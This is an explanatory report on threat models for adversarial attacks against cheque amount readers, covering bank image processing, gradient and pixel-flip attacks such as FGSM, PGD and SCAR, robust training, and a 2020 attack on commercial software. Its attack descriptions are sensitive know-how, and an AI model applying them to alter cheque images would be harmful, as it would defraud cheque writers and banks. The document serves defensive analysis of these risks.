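# Realistic threat models for adversarial attacks on digit readers in cheque processing

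## How banks read handwritten amounts and what a threat model states

A cheque is a written order to a bank to pay a stated sum from the writer's account to a named payee. The writer gives the sum in both figures and words, and for most of the history of cheques a clerk read it and keyed it into the bank's books. Since the 1990s, software has done a growing part of this work by finding the amount in an image of the cheque and returning a number. The software sometimes misreads cheques by accident, but researchers have found that someone can also cause errors deliberately by changing a few well-chosen pixels, so that the software returns a wrong amount while a person still sees the right one. An image changed in this way is called an adversarial example. Reading the digits is only one step between a customer handing over a cheque and the bank paying it, so the harm an adversarial example could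 do depends on the rest of the process.

*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) illustrates an attack on commercial cheque-reading software with a cheque for $401. Its box on the right contains the figures "401", called the courtesy amount, and a separate line contains the words "four hundred and one", called the legal amount. *Handwritten Bank Check Recognition of Courtesy Amounts* (Palacios, Gupta and Wang, 2004) explains that the words give the cheque its official value and the figures are there for convenience, but banks mostly work from the figures.

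### Why banks work from images

Until the early 2000s, paper cheques travelled from the bank that took the deposit to the bank that had to pay. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 70 jets flew cheques around the United States every night. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 grounded all civil aircraft, including these jets, the Federal Reserve organised a ground transport network. It also kept crediting banks for cheques it could not yet collect, at a cost of billions of dollars.

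Congress then passed the Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act, known as Check 21, which took effect in October 2004. It created the substitute check, a paper reproduction with the same legal force as the original. The Federal Reserve Board's *Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act* explains that a bank can hold back the original, process the cheque electronically, and still supply paper to any bank that wants it. The law was meant to save money, and the rules did not require any bank to change its practice, as the Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Banking* points out. Even so, more than 99 per cent of the cheques the Federal Reserve processes are now images, by the Atlanta Fed's count, whereas all were paper in October 2004. New Zealand had made a similar change in 1995, and Britain changed its law in 2015.

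Once paper cheques no longer had to reach the paying bank, the payee's bank could also accept deposits without the paper. In mobile deposit, the payee sends photographs of the cheque through a banking app. *Remote Check Truncation Systems* (Malik, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2020) reports that all major American banks now offer this, and notes that it moves trust away from the human teller. The payee of the $401 cheque photographs the front and back at home, and nobody at the bank handles the paper.

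### From photograph to black and white

Software in the app or at the bank finds the edges of the cheque, straightens it and crops out the background. It then binarises the image, turning colour or grey into pure black and white. The simplest method uses one level of grey as a threshold, making every darker pixel black and every lighter pixel white. In *A Two-stage CNN Based Computer Vision Framework for Automated Validation*, Chakraborty, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) use a common refinement called Otsu's method, which derives the threshold from the image itself by finding the level that best separates dark pixels from light ones. The difficulties they list include stamps, dots and stray lines that survive the conversion, damage to the writing when these marks are cleaned away, and bad thresholds from photographs that are too bright or too dark.

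One reason for working in black and white is that banks exchange cheques in that form. The American standard for cheque-image files, ANSI's *TIFF Image Format for Image Exchange* (2014), covers only black-and-white images. According to advice on BankersOnline from when Check 21 came in, the Federal Reserve would refuse grey-scale images and wanted 200 to 240 dots per inch. UMB (2025), an American bank, still asks business customers for cheque designs whose background washes out at this resolution. At 200 dots per inch, a digit a quarter of an inch tall is 50 pixels high.

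Each image also has to pass a quality test. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Check 21-Enabled Products Technical Information* refers to a set of measurements on every cheque, each with a failure threshold. The BankersOnline list includes document size, torn corners and skew. A clean image passes such tests whatever amount it shows.

### The line at the foot of the cheque

The MICR (magnetic ink character recognition) line is a row of characters machine-printed in magnetic ink along the bottom edge of the cheque. Sorting machines detect a distinct magnetic signal from each character, with accuracy that Palacios and colleagues describe as near perfect. Under the American legal definition quoted in USLegal's *MICR Line Law and Legal Definition*, the line may contain the bank's routing number, the account number, the cheque number, the amount "and other information".

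The magnetic ink line on a blank cheque contains the bank and account numbers, and usually the cheque number, but not the amount. The bank therefore cannot read the amount there and ignore the handwriting. A teller or the processing department of the bank that takes the deposit adds the amount at the bottom right later, as BankersOnline explains. A substitute check also carries the amount in magnetic ink, according to the Boston Fed's *Preparing for Check 21*. The payee's name, the date and the signature are outside the line.

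When the cheque is deposited, the $401 appears only in handwriting, so the magnetic line can't be used to check it. Later machines read the amount the first bank settles on almost without fail. If the first bank misreads the amount and doesn't catch the error, the wrong figure is passed on as if it were correct.

### Finding and reading the two amounts

Before reading the amount, the software has to find the right patches of the image. This is easy on standard personal cheques. Gopinadhan (2026), in *Open Annotations and Synthetic Data for Field Localisation in Indian Bank Cheques*, used no machine learning and simply assumed that the courtesy-amount box on a new cheque sits at the average position of the boxes on the training cheques. On all ten test cheques, the predicted box overlapped the true one well enough to count as correct. Business cheques are harder because they follow no common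 layout, and a cheque number, a date or a "not to exceed" figure can look like the amount.

The next step is to read the figures. Handwritten digits can touch, overlap or break apart, and Palacios and colleagues found joined digits on one cheque in five in a sample of 1,500 from Brazilian banks. Their system cuts the handwriting into candidate digits, corrects the slant, evens out the stroke thickness and shrinks each candidate to a grid of 17 by 12 black or white pixels. Several small neural networks then classify each grid as a digit from 0 to 9 or reject it. If they reject it, the system assumes the piece contains two digits and tries other cuts. Finally, it checks that the string is formatted as an amount of money, with two digits after the decimal mark and groups of three before it. This check removes some invalid readings, but it doesn't protect against a change from 401 to 701, since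 both are valid amounts.

Courtesy amount recognition (CAR) software reads the amount in figures, and legal amount recognition (LAR) software reads the amount in words. Commercial products have long done both. *Industrial bank check processing* describes one such product, A2iA CheckReader, which reads cursive, hand-printed or machine-printed amounts, in numerals or words, on cheques from several English- and French-speaking countries. In the commercial software that Balkanski and colleagues licensed, CAR and LAR are two independent models, and the software flags the cheque if their results differ. On the example cheque, 401 has to match "four hundred and one".

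Mobile deposit apps usually ask the customer to type the amount, which gives the bank a third number to compare with the two machine readings. The bank can stop a deposit if the three disagree, though banks publish little about how they weigh them. The typed amount protects well against mistakes but less well against fraud, because the same person types the amount and supplies the image.

### Confidence, rejects and errors

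Even when the readings agree, a cheque may need human review before payment. The reader gives each candidate amount a confidence score, and if the score falls below a threshold set by the bank, a clerk reads the image and keys in the number. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) gives the best public account of choosing that threshold. It describes a cheque reader built around LeNet-5, an early convolutional neural network. Several American banks used the reader from June 1996, and by 1998 it was reading millions of cheques a day.

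The system read only the courtesy amount. One module proposed places where the amount might be, another proposed ways to cut the ink into characters, and LeNet-5 scored each piece against the printable characters and a "rubbish" class. A grammar then discarded sequences that could not be amounts. Each remaining reading had a penalty that summed the uncertainty from every stage, and the system chose the reading with the lowest penalty.

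A low penalty does not yet mean that the answer is safe, because a second reading may have one almost as low. The system therefore estimated the probability of the winning amount given the image, by comparing its penalty with those of all its rivals. In simplified form, if c(a) is the total penalty for amount a, the confidence in 401 is

e^(−c(401)) divided by the sum of e^(−c(a)) over all candidate amounts a.

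Suppose the penalties are 1 for 401, 4 for 701 and 5 for 901. The confidence in 401 is then about 94 per cent. If a change to the image lowers the penalty for 701 to 1 as well, the confidence in each of those two amounts is just under 50 per cent, and the cheque goes to a clerk under any sensible threshold. To get the wrong amount accepted, an attacker therefore has to raise the penalty for the correct amount, 401, as well as lower the penalty for 701.

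The banks had told the designers that such a machine would be worth buying if it read half of all cheques correctly and misread fewer than 1 per cent, with people reading the rest. The table compares this target with both teams' results.

| Case | Unit | Read correctly | Rejected | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' threshold for a worthwhile reader, in LeCun and colleagues | Cheques | 50% | 49% | 1% |
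| LeCun and colleagues, earlier system | 646 machine-printed business cheques | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| LeCun and colleagues, 1998 system | The same 646 cheques | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Palacios and colleagues, two of three networks must agree | 15,000 single digits | 92.7% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Palacios and colleagues, all three must agree | 15,000 single digits | 87.3% | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Palacios and colleagues, three networks of different types must all agree | 15,000 single digits | 84.0% | 15.6% | 0.4% |

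The 82 per cent figure is for machine print and is a poor guide to handwriting, which is harder to read. Palacios and colleagues cite reading rates of only 20 to 60 per cent, with errors of 1 to 3 per cent, for complete cheque-reading systems that banks were then beginning to install.

In their own digit results, a stricter vote among the networks halves the misreadings but doubles the rejects. The effect is larger for a whole amount, because one doubtful digit is enough to reject the cheque. If mistakes were independent across the five digits of "401.00", the networks would read about 68 per cent of such amounts correctly under the looser rule, reject 25 per cent and misread between 6 and 7 per cent. Under the strict rule they would read 51 per cent correctly, reject 47 per cent and misread a little over 2 per cent. This calculation is rough and ignores the comparison with the words, but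 it explains why no bank raises the threshold until the errors disappear. Even the strict rule, which leaves some errors, would send almost half the cheques to a clerk.

Banks have good reason to prefer that a machine reject a character rather than misread it. When the machine rejects a character, a clerk keys it in. A misread character goes unnoticed at first, and finding and correcting it later may cost more than the cheque is worth, according to the patent *Courtesy amount read and transaction balancing system* (Google Patents). Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *General Notes* on cheque adjustments, the depositing bank also pays a fee for quality problems in the work it sends in, including wrongly encoded items. Banks therefore had procedures for correcting wrong amounts long before anyone thought of adversarial examples, and the same procedures apply whether an attacker or bad handwriting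 causes the misreading.

### What outsiders know about current readers

Much less is public about the readers banks use now than about the machine of 1998. The fullest independent description comes from Balkanski and colleagues, who licensed software from firms that supply major American banks. The software takes a black-and-white image, applies separate models to the amount in digits and the amount in words, and returns a short list of the most probable amounts, each with a confidence score. It flags a cheque if the models disagree or confidence is low. Independent error rates for such products on ordinary cheques are hard to find, and the old rates should not be used instead, because character recognition has improved a great deal since 2004.

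Banks also apply other controls after the digit reader. According to FedPayments Improvement's *In-Clearing Check Fraud Prevention*, paying banks combine automated analysis with manual review. Their software looks for unusual serial numbers, payees and amounts, and it can estimate from the image whether a cheque is forged or altered. Practice also varies widely between countries. Chakraborty and colleagues report that many developing countries still process cheques mainly by hand, and where a clerk reads every amount there is no digit reader to attack.

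### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that a model misreads but a person still reads correctly. Someone who uses a pen to turn the 4 in 401 into a convincing 9 has committed a crime by altering the cheque, but has not made an adversarial example, because a person would also read the amount as 901.

An untargeted attack tries to make the model give any wrong output, while a targeted attack tries to make it give a particular one. In the notation of Balkanski and colleagues, F(x) is the list of confidence scores that the model gives for image x, y is the true amount and t is the amount the attacker wants. The untargeted attacker looks for an image x′ close to x that makes the score for y in F(x′) as low as possible, and the targeted attacker looks for one that makes the score for t as high as possible. An untargeted attack is often enough for a researcher working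 on single digits in a laboratory, but it is nearly useless on a cheque, because the model would probably misread the figures and the words as different amounts, and the mismatch would bring in a clerk. To have the $401 cheque paid as $701, the attacker needs the model to read the figures as 701 and the words as "seven hundred and one", both with high confidence.

Two common measures of "nearby" are the L0 distance, which is the number of pixels that differ between two images, and the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change made to any single pixel. The toy example below illustrates the difference with a crude 4, three pixels wide and five high, in shades from 0 (black) to 255 (white), beside two altered versions.

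| Row | Original 4 | Every pixel moved by 10 | One pixel changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 240 20 | 30 230 30 | 20 **20** 20 |
| 2 | 20 240 20 | 30 230 30 | 20 240 20 |
| 3 | 20 20 20 | 30 30 30 | 20 20 20 |
| 4 | 240 240 20 | 230 230 30 | 240 240 20 |
| 5 | 240 240 20 | 230 230 30 | 240 240 20 |

In the middle version, all 15 pixels differ from the original, so the L0 distance is 15. No pixel value changes by more than 10, so the L-infinity distance is 10, and the image looks like the same 4, slightly faded. In the right-hand version, one pixel changes by 220, so the L0 distance is 1 and the L-infinity distance is 220. That pixel closes the top of the 4 and makes it a 9 for people as well as machines, so the image is not an adversarial example despite the tiny L0 distance. On a real scan, where a digit is 50 pixels high, one changed pixel is a speck, and a dozen along the edge of a stroke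 look like the ordinary roughness of ink. In pure black-and-white images, only the L0 distance is informative, because a pixel either stays the same or flips completely. Binarisation with a threshold of 128 would remove the change in the middle version and keep the one on the right.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute gradients through it, which show for every pixel at once how a small change would move the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. If these include confidence scores, the attacker can change a pixel and keep the change if the score for the true amount falls. If the model returns only a single answer or a string of text, most changes have no visible effect and the search is far slower. Each submission of an image to the model is a query, and black-box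 attacks can need thousands of them. An attacker who cannot make that many can try a transfer attack, which means building the adversarial example on a model they own and hoping that it also works on the bank's.

### Five parts of a threat model

An attack's success rate alone is a poor measure of its danger, because it leaves out the conditions under which the attack succeeded. A threat model describes those conditions, and one for cheque readers needs five parts.

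| Part | What it states | Applied to the $401 cheque |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The wrong output that the attacker needs | Figures and words both read as 701, with confidence above the bank's threshold |
| Knowledge | What the attacker can see of the model | Full internals, scores from a licensed copy, or only the fate of a deposit |
| Means | Where and how the attacker can change the input | Ink on the paper, a printed cheque, or an image file in place of the photograph |
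| Attempts | How many queries the attacker gets before someone notices | Unlimited on a private copy, few through a customer's own account |
| Gain | What success is worth after costs and risks | At most $300 more than the cheque would have paid honestly |

The parts of a threat model depend on each other. An attacker who works with pen and paper cannot count on any particular pixel reaching the reader as intended, because the change first passes through the camera, cropping and binarisation. Image injection, which means feeding the app a prepared file in place of the camera's image, bypasses the camera but requires control over the phone or the app. Knowledge can partly replace attempts, and attempts can partly replace knowledge. An attacker who has the model's internals may need no queries, while one who sees only scores must use queries to make up for the missing information. At a bank,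 each query is a deposit tied to a named account and to an amount that the customer typed.

Of the parts of a threat model, laboratory work most often omits the attacker's gain, because nobody profits from a misread digit in a test set. On a cheque, the direction of the error matters as well as its size. A payee profits if the software reads too high an amount and loses if it reads too low, while the reverse is true for the writer of the cheque. The attacker also has to keep the money. The writer of the $401 cheque knows what he wrote and can spot the error when a $701 debit appears on his next statement.

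## Laboratory attacks on handwritten digits

Most published attacks on digit readers use a set of images called MNIST. Yann LeCun, one of the designers of the 1998 cheque reader, compiled it with Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges from the handwriting of American census staff and school pupils. It contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image shows one digit on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, and each pixel has a grey level from 0 to 255. Unlike in the toy 4 of the previous section, 0 is blank paper and 255 is full ink. Researchers often divide the levels by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

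In the usual experiment, a researcher trains a network until it reads about 99 per cent of the test images correctly. The researcher then alters the test images within a fixed budget, such as a change of at most 0.3 to any pixel, and counts how many the network still reads correctly. The budget takes the place of human judgement, because researchers rarely ask people whether an altered 4 still looks like a 4. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a reason for allowing large changes on MNIST, which is that its images are "essentially binary". Each pixel is roughly ink or no ink, so people can easily read a digit after every pixel has changed by a quarter of the scale.

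### Attacks that follow the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues also introduced the simplest of the standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It alters the whole image in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y is the true digit, θ is the network's weights and ε is the budget. The loss L grows as the network gives the true digit a lower probability. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became darker. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, and the L-infinity distance between x and x′ is ε.

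Such small changes work because their effects add up. If a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight of average size m and sums the results, FGSM shifts the sum by ε × m × n. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the shift is 9.8, although each pixel contributes very little. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

Goodfellow and colleagues made a simple one-layer classifier misread 99.9 per cent of the MNIST test images by changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same attack made a stronger network misread 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence in its wrong answers of 97.6 per cent, which would pass a bank's confidence threshold.

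Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times in smaller strides:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used 40 steps with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.3, starting from a random point within ε of the original image. Because the attack recomputes the gradient at every step, it can follow a curve in the loss that FGSM would overshoot. Their strongest version took 100 steps and restarted 20 times for each image.

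Both formulas contain θ, so these are white-box attacks, and the attacker can try as many altered images as computing time allows. The formulas also assume that every pixel reaches the network at exactly the level the attacker chose, and that the network's output varies smoothly with those levels. An outsider attacking a bank's reader would need a transfer attack instead. *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition* (2026) describes one on handwriting readers, using FGSM and PGD changes computed on a network called EfficientNet.

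### What binarisation removes

Suppose the digit reader first turns every grey level from 0 to 127 into white and every level from 128 to 255 into black. A change then matters only if it moves a pixel across the boundary between 127 and 128. With a budget of 25 levels, about 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can flip any pixel with a level from 103 to 152. With 76 levels, the common budget of 0.3, the attacker can flip any pixel from 52 to 203.

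| Pixel | Original level | Moved by 25 levels | Moved by 76 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank paper | 0 | 25, stays white | 76, stays white |
| Faint edge of a stroke | 60 | 85, stays white | 136, turns black |
| Middling edge, just below the threshold | 110 | 135, turns black | 186, turns black |
| Middling edge, just above the threshold | 140 | 115, turns white | 64, turns white |
| Dark edge of a stroke | 190 | 165, stays black | 114, turns white |
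| Full ink | 255 | 230, stays black | 179, stays black |

The larger budget covers 152 of the 256 possible levels, but few MNIST pixels have those levels. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, report that 81 per cent of the pixels in the test images are exactly 0. With one threshold in the middle of the scale, flipping a blank or fully inked pixel takes a change of 128 levels, half the scale. With a budget of 0.15, or 38 levels, only 2.9 per cent of all pixels, about 23 per image, can cross that threshold. An attack such as FGSM spreads its changes over all 784 pixels, and binarisation removes the change in about 97 per cent of them.

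The remaining 23 pixels lie mostly along the edges of strokes, and an attacker who chooses carefully among them can still cause misreadings. Coutinho and colleagues tested this on WiSARD, a classifier that stores black-and-white patterns in lookup tables and so has no gradient for an attacker to follow. They first trained an ordinary network to imitate WiSARD, then ran gradient attacks on the imitation. With a single threshold, these attacks fooled the imitation on about nine in ten of the images that WiSARD read correctly. Even with the best of the four attacks, fewer than 9 per cent of those successes also fooled WiSARD.

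Their other attack queried WiSARD directly and used its scores. Each step moved a random pixel just across a threshold and generally kept the change if the true digit's lead over its nearest rival shrank. Within 5,000 steps, the attack succeeded on 62 per cent of 200 images, including a few that WiSARD had misread from the start. The permitted distortion was large enough to push about 36 blank pixels over the threshold. Binarisation therefore protects well against faint noise made on another model, but rather poorly against someone who can query the reader thousands of times and flip whole pixels.

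*Adversarial Ink* (2023) limits each pixel's change in proportion to its value, so blank paper stays blank and only the ink varies. The result looks like the work of a blotchy pen or a poor photocopier, which people would find less suspicious than grey haze over the whole cheque. The paper lists cheques among the documents to try next. Binarisation would also remove most of this variation, since solid ink stays black until it has lost half its darkness.

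### Robust training and its blind spot

The best-known defence on MNIST is to train the network on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a contest between two sides, in which training looks for the weights θ that minimise

the average over training images of [the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed changes δ].

PGD approximately solves the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem. The trainer replaces each training image with its PGD version and then adjusts the weights as usual. A network with ordinary training read 99.2 per cent of the clean test images correctly, but only 6.4 per cent after FGSM at 0.3. A network of the same design trained on PGD images read 98.8 per cent of the clean images, 95.6 per cent after FGSM and 89.3 per cent after the strongest PGD attack. When the attacker had to build the images on an independently trained copy, accuracy stayed above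 95 per cent.

These figures made MNIST look nearly solved, but a year later *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) tested Mądry's network against attacks with other budgets. The paper compared it with an ordinary network, the same kind of network with binarised input, and a new design called analysis by synthesis. This design learns a separate model of how each digit looks and classifies an image by which of the ten models can best reproduce it. The table gives the accuracy left after the best attack found for each image.

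| Model | Clean images | Every pixel may change by up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels may change by any amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 19% |
| Network with binarised input | 98.5% | 64% | 38% |
| Mądry's robustly trained network | 98.8% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis, binarised input | 99.0% | 77% | 82% |

Putting a threshold in front of a network, without robust training, gives most of the protection that Mądry's method does against changes in brightness. When the attacker can change a few pixels completely, Mądry's network does worse than one with no defence. Changing four pixels is enough to make it misread half of its test images. One likely explanation is that robust training taught the network something close to a threshold. Coutinho and colleagues note that Mądry's team had seen threshold-like behaviour in the early layers. *Robust Classification using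 Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) put an explicit threshold in front of Mądry's design and reported that it improved robustness with less training time.

The last column of the table is the one that matters for a cheque reader that works in black and white. A supplier that advertised such a reader's robustness at 0.3 would be reporting protection against changes that binarisation mostly removes.

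Researchers still use MNIST in 2025 and 2026, mainly to try out ideas quickly. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) keeps the perturbation budget of 0.3 because earlier work used it, and reports that PGD training reduces the estimated loss under attack to about 0.08. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can invent better machine-learning methods, includes a robust-training task on MNIST, with Mądry's method still among the baselines.

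Newer designs have not clearly overtaken Mądry's 2017 network. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) limits how fast a model's output can change as the image changes. The model keeps about 81 per cent accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.2, less than Mądry's network kept at 0.3. At 0.4, where Mądry's network had lost much of its accuracy, the newer model still keeps about 43 per cent. FGSM is a weak test, though, and Mądry and colleagues warned against relying on it alone. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) used AutoAttack, a standard battery of stronger attacks, on models that classify an image from the weights of a small network fitted to it. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.6 to 44 per cent at the largest of four budgets. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tested 13 models with PGD on QMNIST, a reconstruction of the same digit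 collection. In its image-by-image comparisons, a robustly trained kernel machine, which classifies by similarity to stored examples, resisted the attack best.

Schott and colleagues proposed calling MNIST solved once a model reads 99 per cent of the images and can be fooled only by images that look ambiguous to people too. None of these results comes near that standard. They also mostly concern brightness, so a bank can learn little from them about its exposure to flipped pixels.

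### SCAR, an attack made for black and white

Balkanski and colleagues designed SCAR, a black-box attack for black-and-white images that relies on the reader's confidence scores. Trying every possibility is infeasible, because there are about 35 million billion ways to choose seven pixels out of 784.

The SCAR attack chooses one pixel at a time. For each candidate pixel, it runs the digit reader on a copy of the image with that pixel flipped and records the gain, which is the fall in confidence in the true digit. Suppose the reader gives a 4 a confidence of 0.98. Flipping one pixel lowers this to 0.97, a gain of 0.01, and flipping another lowers it to 0.80, a gain of 0.18. The attack keeps the second flip and starts again from the altered image. It stops when the reader's top answer is no longer 4 or when it has reached its limit on flips. In the targeted version, the gain is the rise in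 confidence in the digit the attacker wants.

This greedy method can miss a pair of pixels that have no effect when flipped alone but cause a misreading when flipped together. The plain version, called Vanilla-SCAR, can also leave a black speck in the middle of white paper, where it is easy to see. It needs many queries because it tests every pixel before every flip, which takes up to 784 queries each time, or almost 5,500 for seven flips.

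The full version of SCAR avoids stray specks by flipping only pixels on the boundary between black and white. A white pixel qualifies if at least one of its eight neighbours is black, and a black pixel if at least one neighbour is white. The changes make the stroke a little rougher or thicker. This restriction usually requires a few extra flips, since the most damaging pixel may not be on the boundary.

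To save queries, SCAR uses two regularities that the researchers observed. Pixels with a large gain tend to lie next to each other, and a pixel with a large gain in one round tends to have one in the next. Each round therefore runs as follows:

1. Test the neighbours of the pixel flipped last, together with any pixels whose last recorded gain was at least 0.1.
2. If the best of these still has a gain of at least 0.1, flip it and go to the next round.
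3. Otherwise test all the boundary pixels and flip the best one, however small its gain.

The attack may flip a limited number of pixels, up to one fifth of the average number of ink pixels per character. If the average is 100, it may flip up to 20.

### Results on single digits and on Uruguayan amounts

Balkanski and colleagues binarised MNIST at a threshold of 128 and trained five kinds of model on it, from a simple linear classifier to LeNet-5, the network in the 1998 cheque reader. They drew 100 test images at random, ten of each digit, from those the model read correctly. The Vanilla-SCAR attack flipped at most seven pixels per image and fooled a convolutional network with 99 per cent accuracy in 80 per cent of cases. SCAR did almost as well with far fewer queries and less visible changes.

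A hundred images is a small sample. If the true rate were 80 per cent, another 100 images could easily give 72 or 88. The finding that a few flips are usually enough does not depend on that level of precision. Both versions of SCAR came close to 100 per cent within the full allowance on the models the paper discusses in detail.

The researchers ran two other attacks, SimBA and Pointwise, for comparison. SimBA flips a randomly chosen pixel and keeps the change if the reader's confidence in the true digit falls at all. Pointwise, introduced by Schott and colleagues, adds black and white specks to the image until the reader makes a mistake, then restores the original pixels one by one as long as the mistake remains. It needs only the reader's answer, not its confidence scores.

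The second test was closer to banking because it used ORAND-CAR-A, a collection of 5,793 images of amounts in figures, each two to eight digits long, from real cheques at a Uruguayan bank. The researchers trained a reader on 2,009 of the images and attacked a random selection of the rest. The reader processes the whole string at once, using a type of network that carries information along a sequence, so it does not need to cut the amount into separate digits first. Its precision of 85.7 per cent would have won the 2014 competition for which the collection was made.

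| Attack | Single MNIST digits, convolutional network | Uruguayan amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla-SCAR | Close to 100% fooled, with the fewest flips | Results similar to those on MNIST |
| SCAR | Close to 100% fooled, with slightly more flips and far fewer queries | Results similar to those on MNIST |
| Pointwise | About 85% fooled, with more flips than SCAR | High success with few queries, but more flips than SCAR |
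| SimBA | About 40% fooled before its allowance ran out | Under 20% fooled |

SimBA did badly on the cheque amounts because the images have about 50,000 pixels. Its random flips were spread across several digits, and no digit changed enough to be misread. An attack on a long amount has to concentrate its flips on one character, as SCAR does by testing the pixels next to the last one it flipped.

Another experiment, on printed words, shows why choosing pixels at random is inefficient. Balkanski and colleagues attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source text reader, with 100 four-letter English words. When they tested every pixel of the word "idle", most flips raised Tesseract's confidence in the right answer. Yet a single well-chosen flip turned about half of the 100 words into a different English word. The success rate was lower than on digits, probably because many misspellings are not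 words and so did not count. Digits have less of this protection, because replacing one with another nearly always leaves a valid amount.

The Uruguayan test supports a narrower claim than its source suggests. The images are from real cheques, but the reader is a research model that the attackers trained. It had no confidence threshold and did not also read the amount written in words. It misread roughly one amount in seven without any attack, so a bank could not have run it unsupervised. The attack was also untargeted, so even a change that lowered the amount, such as $401 to $101, would have counted as a success.

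### Why the robustness theorems do not protect a reader

The same paper proves that no attack of this kind can be certain to work on every classifier. In the first theorem, an image has d pixels and a classifier has m possible answers. Some linear classifier exists for which every class contains at least one image that keeps its label after any

d/4 − √(2d log m)/2

pixel flips. For images the size of MNIST's and ten digits, this comes to about 165 flips out of 784, more than twenty times what SCAR usually needed.

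The proof builds the classifier from random templates, one for each digit, in which every pixel is equally likely to be black or white. The classifier assigns an image to the digit whose template it matches best. Two random templates differ in about half their pixels, so there is a set of ten templates that all differ from one another in many pixels. An attacker must therefore flip many pixels of an image identical to one template before another template matches it better.

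That image, however, looks like television static. The theorem covers one such image per class and does not apply to handwriting. A useful digit reader has to tell a 4 from a 9, which may differ only in a short stroke across the top. It cannot make them more distinct by choosing different templates, because people have already settled what the digits look like.

The second theorem uses a classifier that assigns one of two labels, depending essentially on whether more than half of the pixels are white. For a random image in either class, changing the label takes at least √d/8 pixel flips on average, where d is the number of pixels. That lower bound is 3.5 flips for MNIST's 784 pixels, fewer than the seven in the experiment, and 28 flips for a cheque amount of 50,000 pixels. The bound is again for random static, though, and for a classifier that does not recognise digits.

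Balkanski and colleagues also show that SCAR in particular can fail. For some simple classifiers, it needs a number of pixel flips proportional to the size of the image, on most images. This would reassure a bank only if its own reader resembled one of those classifiers. The five models in the experiments, all trained to read real digits, did not resemble them.

### Later attacks on binary images

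An attack that succeeds with seven flipped pixels shows that seven are enough, but a better attack might need fewer. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) used random search guided by the model's scores and report that it beat all the earlier few-pixel attacks they tested on MNIST, including white-box ones. Access to the model's internals therefore helps less here than with FGSM, because gradients describe the effect of small changes and flipping a pixel is a large change.

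White-box methods can still save time. *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (2021) compared SCAR with SpikeFool, a gradient-based attack, on MNIST images binarised at the same threshold. The network read 99.12 per cent of the clean images correctly. SpikeFool found changes of only a few pixels in very little computing time, and SCAR was slower. The comparison is also a useful check on the original SCAR work, because other researchers ran the attack on their own network.

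In *A Black-Box Attack on Optical Character Recognition Systems*, Bayram and Barner (2022) argue that researchers have neglected black-and-white images, although systems that read handwriting, number plates and bank cheques commonly use them. Their attack, named ECoBA (efficient combinatorial black-box adversarial attack) in the published version, searches over combinations of pixels without access to the model's internals. They tested it on two data sets and three classification networks and compared it with earlier methods. The work strengthens the case that classifiers of black-and-white images are generally easy to fool. It adds less about cheques than the title suggests, because the targets were image classifiers and not a working payment system.

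### From a misread digit to a misread payment

In the SCAR experiments on digits, an attack counts as successful as soon as a wrong digit scores higher than the right one, even by a tiny margin. A bank's confidence threshold would catch such a close result, so the attacker would have to keep flipping pixels until the wrong digit scored clearly higher. The figure of seven flips does not include these extra flips. FGSM often produces very confident errors, but binarisation removes most of the pixel changes that cause them.

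The MNIST experiments also give the network a single digit that is already cut out and centred. A cheque reader first has to find the amount and, in many designs, separate and resize the digits. The older system of Palacios and colleagues shrank each digit to 17 by 12 pixels. A digit 50 pixels high on the scan would lose about two thirds of its height, so one flipped pixel would merge with roughly eight others and often disappear. Printing and photographing the cheque would alter the chosen pixels before the digits were even resized.

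The amount in figures on a cheque has to match the amount in words, so Balkanski and colleagues extended the SCAR attack to push both readings towards the same wrong amount. In the single-digit tests, by contrast, any of the nine wrong digits counts as a success.

If the reader mistakes the 4 on the $401 cheque for a digit from 5 to 9, the payee gains between $100 and $500, and if it mistakes the 4 for a digit from 0 to 3, the payee loses between $100 and $400. An equally successful attack on the last digit of the cents gains the payee at most nine cents.

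## The 2020 attack on commercial cheque-reading software

In the last experiment of their 2020 paper, Balkanski and colleagues attacked the amount in both figures and words on each cheque. They tried to make software licensed from suppliers to major American banks misread the amount on 111 cheques, and succeeded with 19. This remains the only reported attack of its kind on commercial cheque readers.

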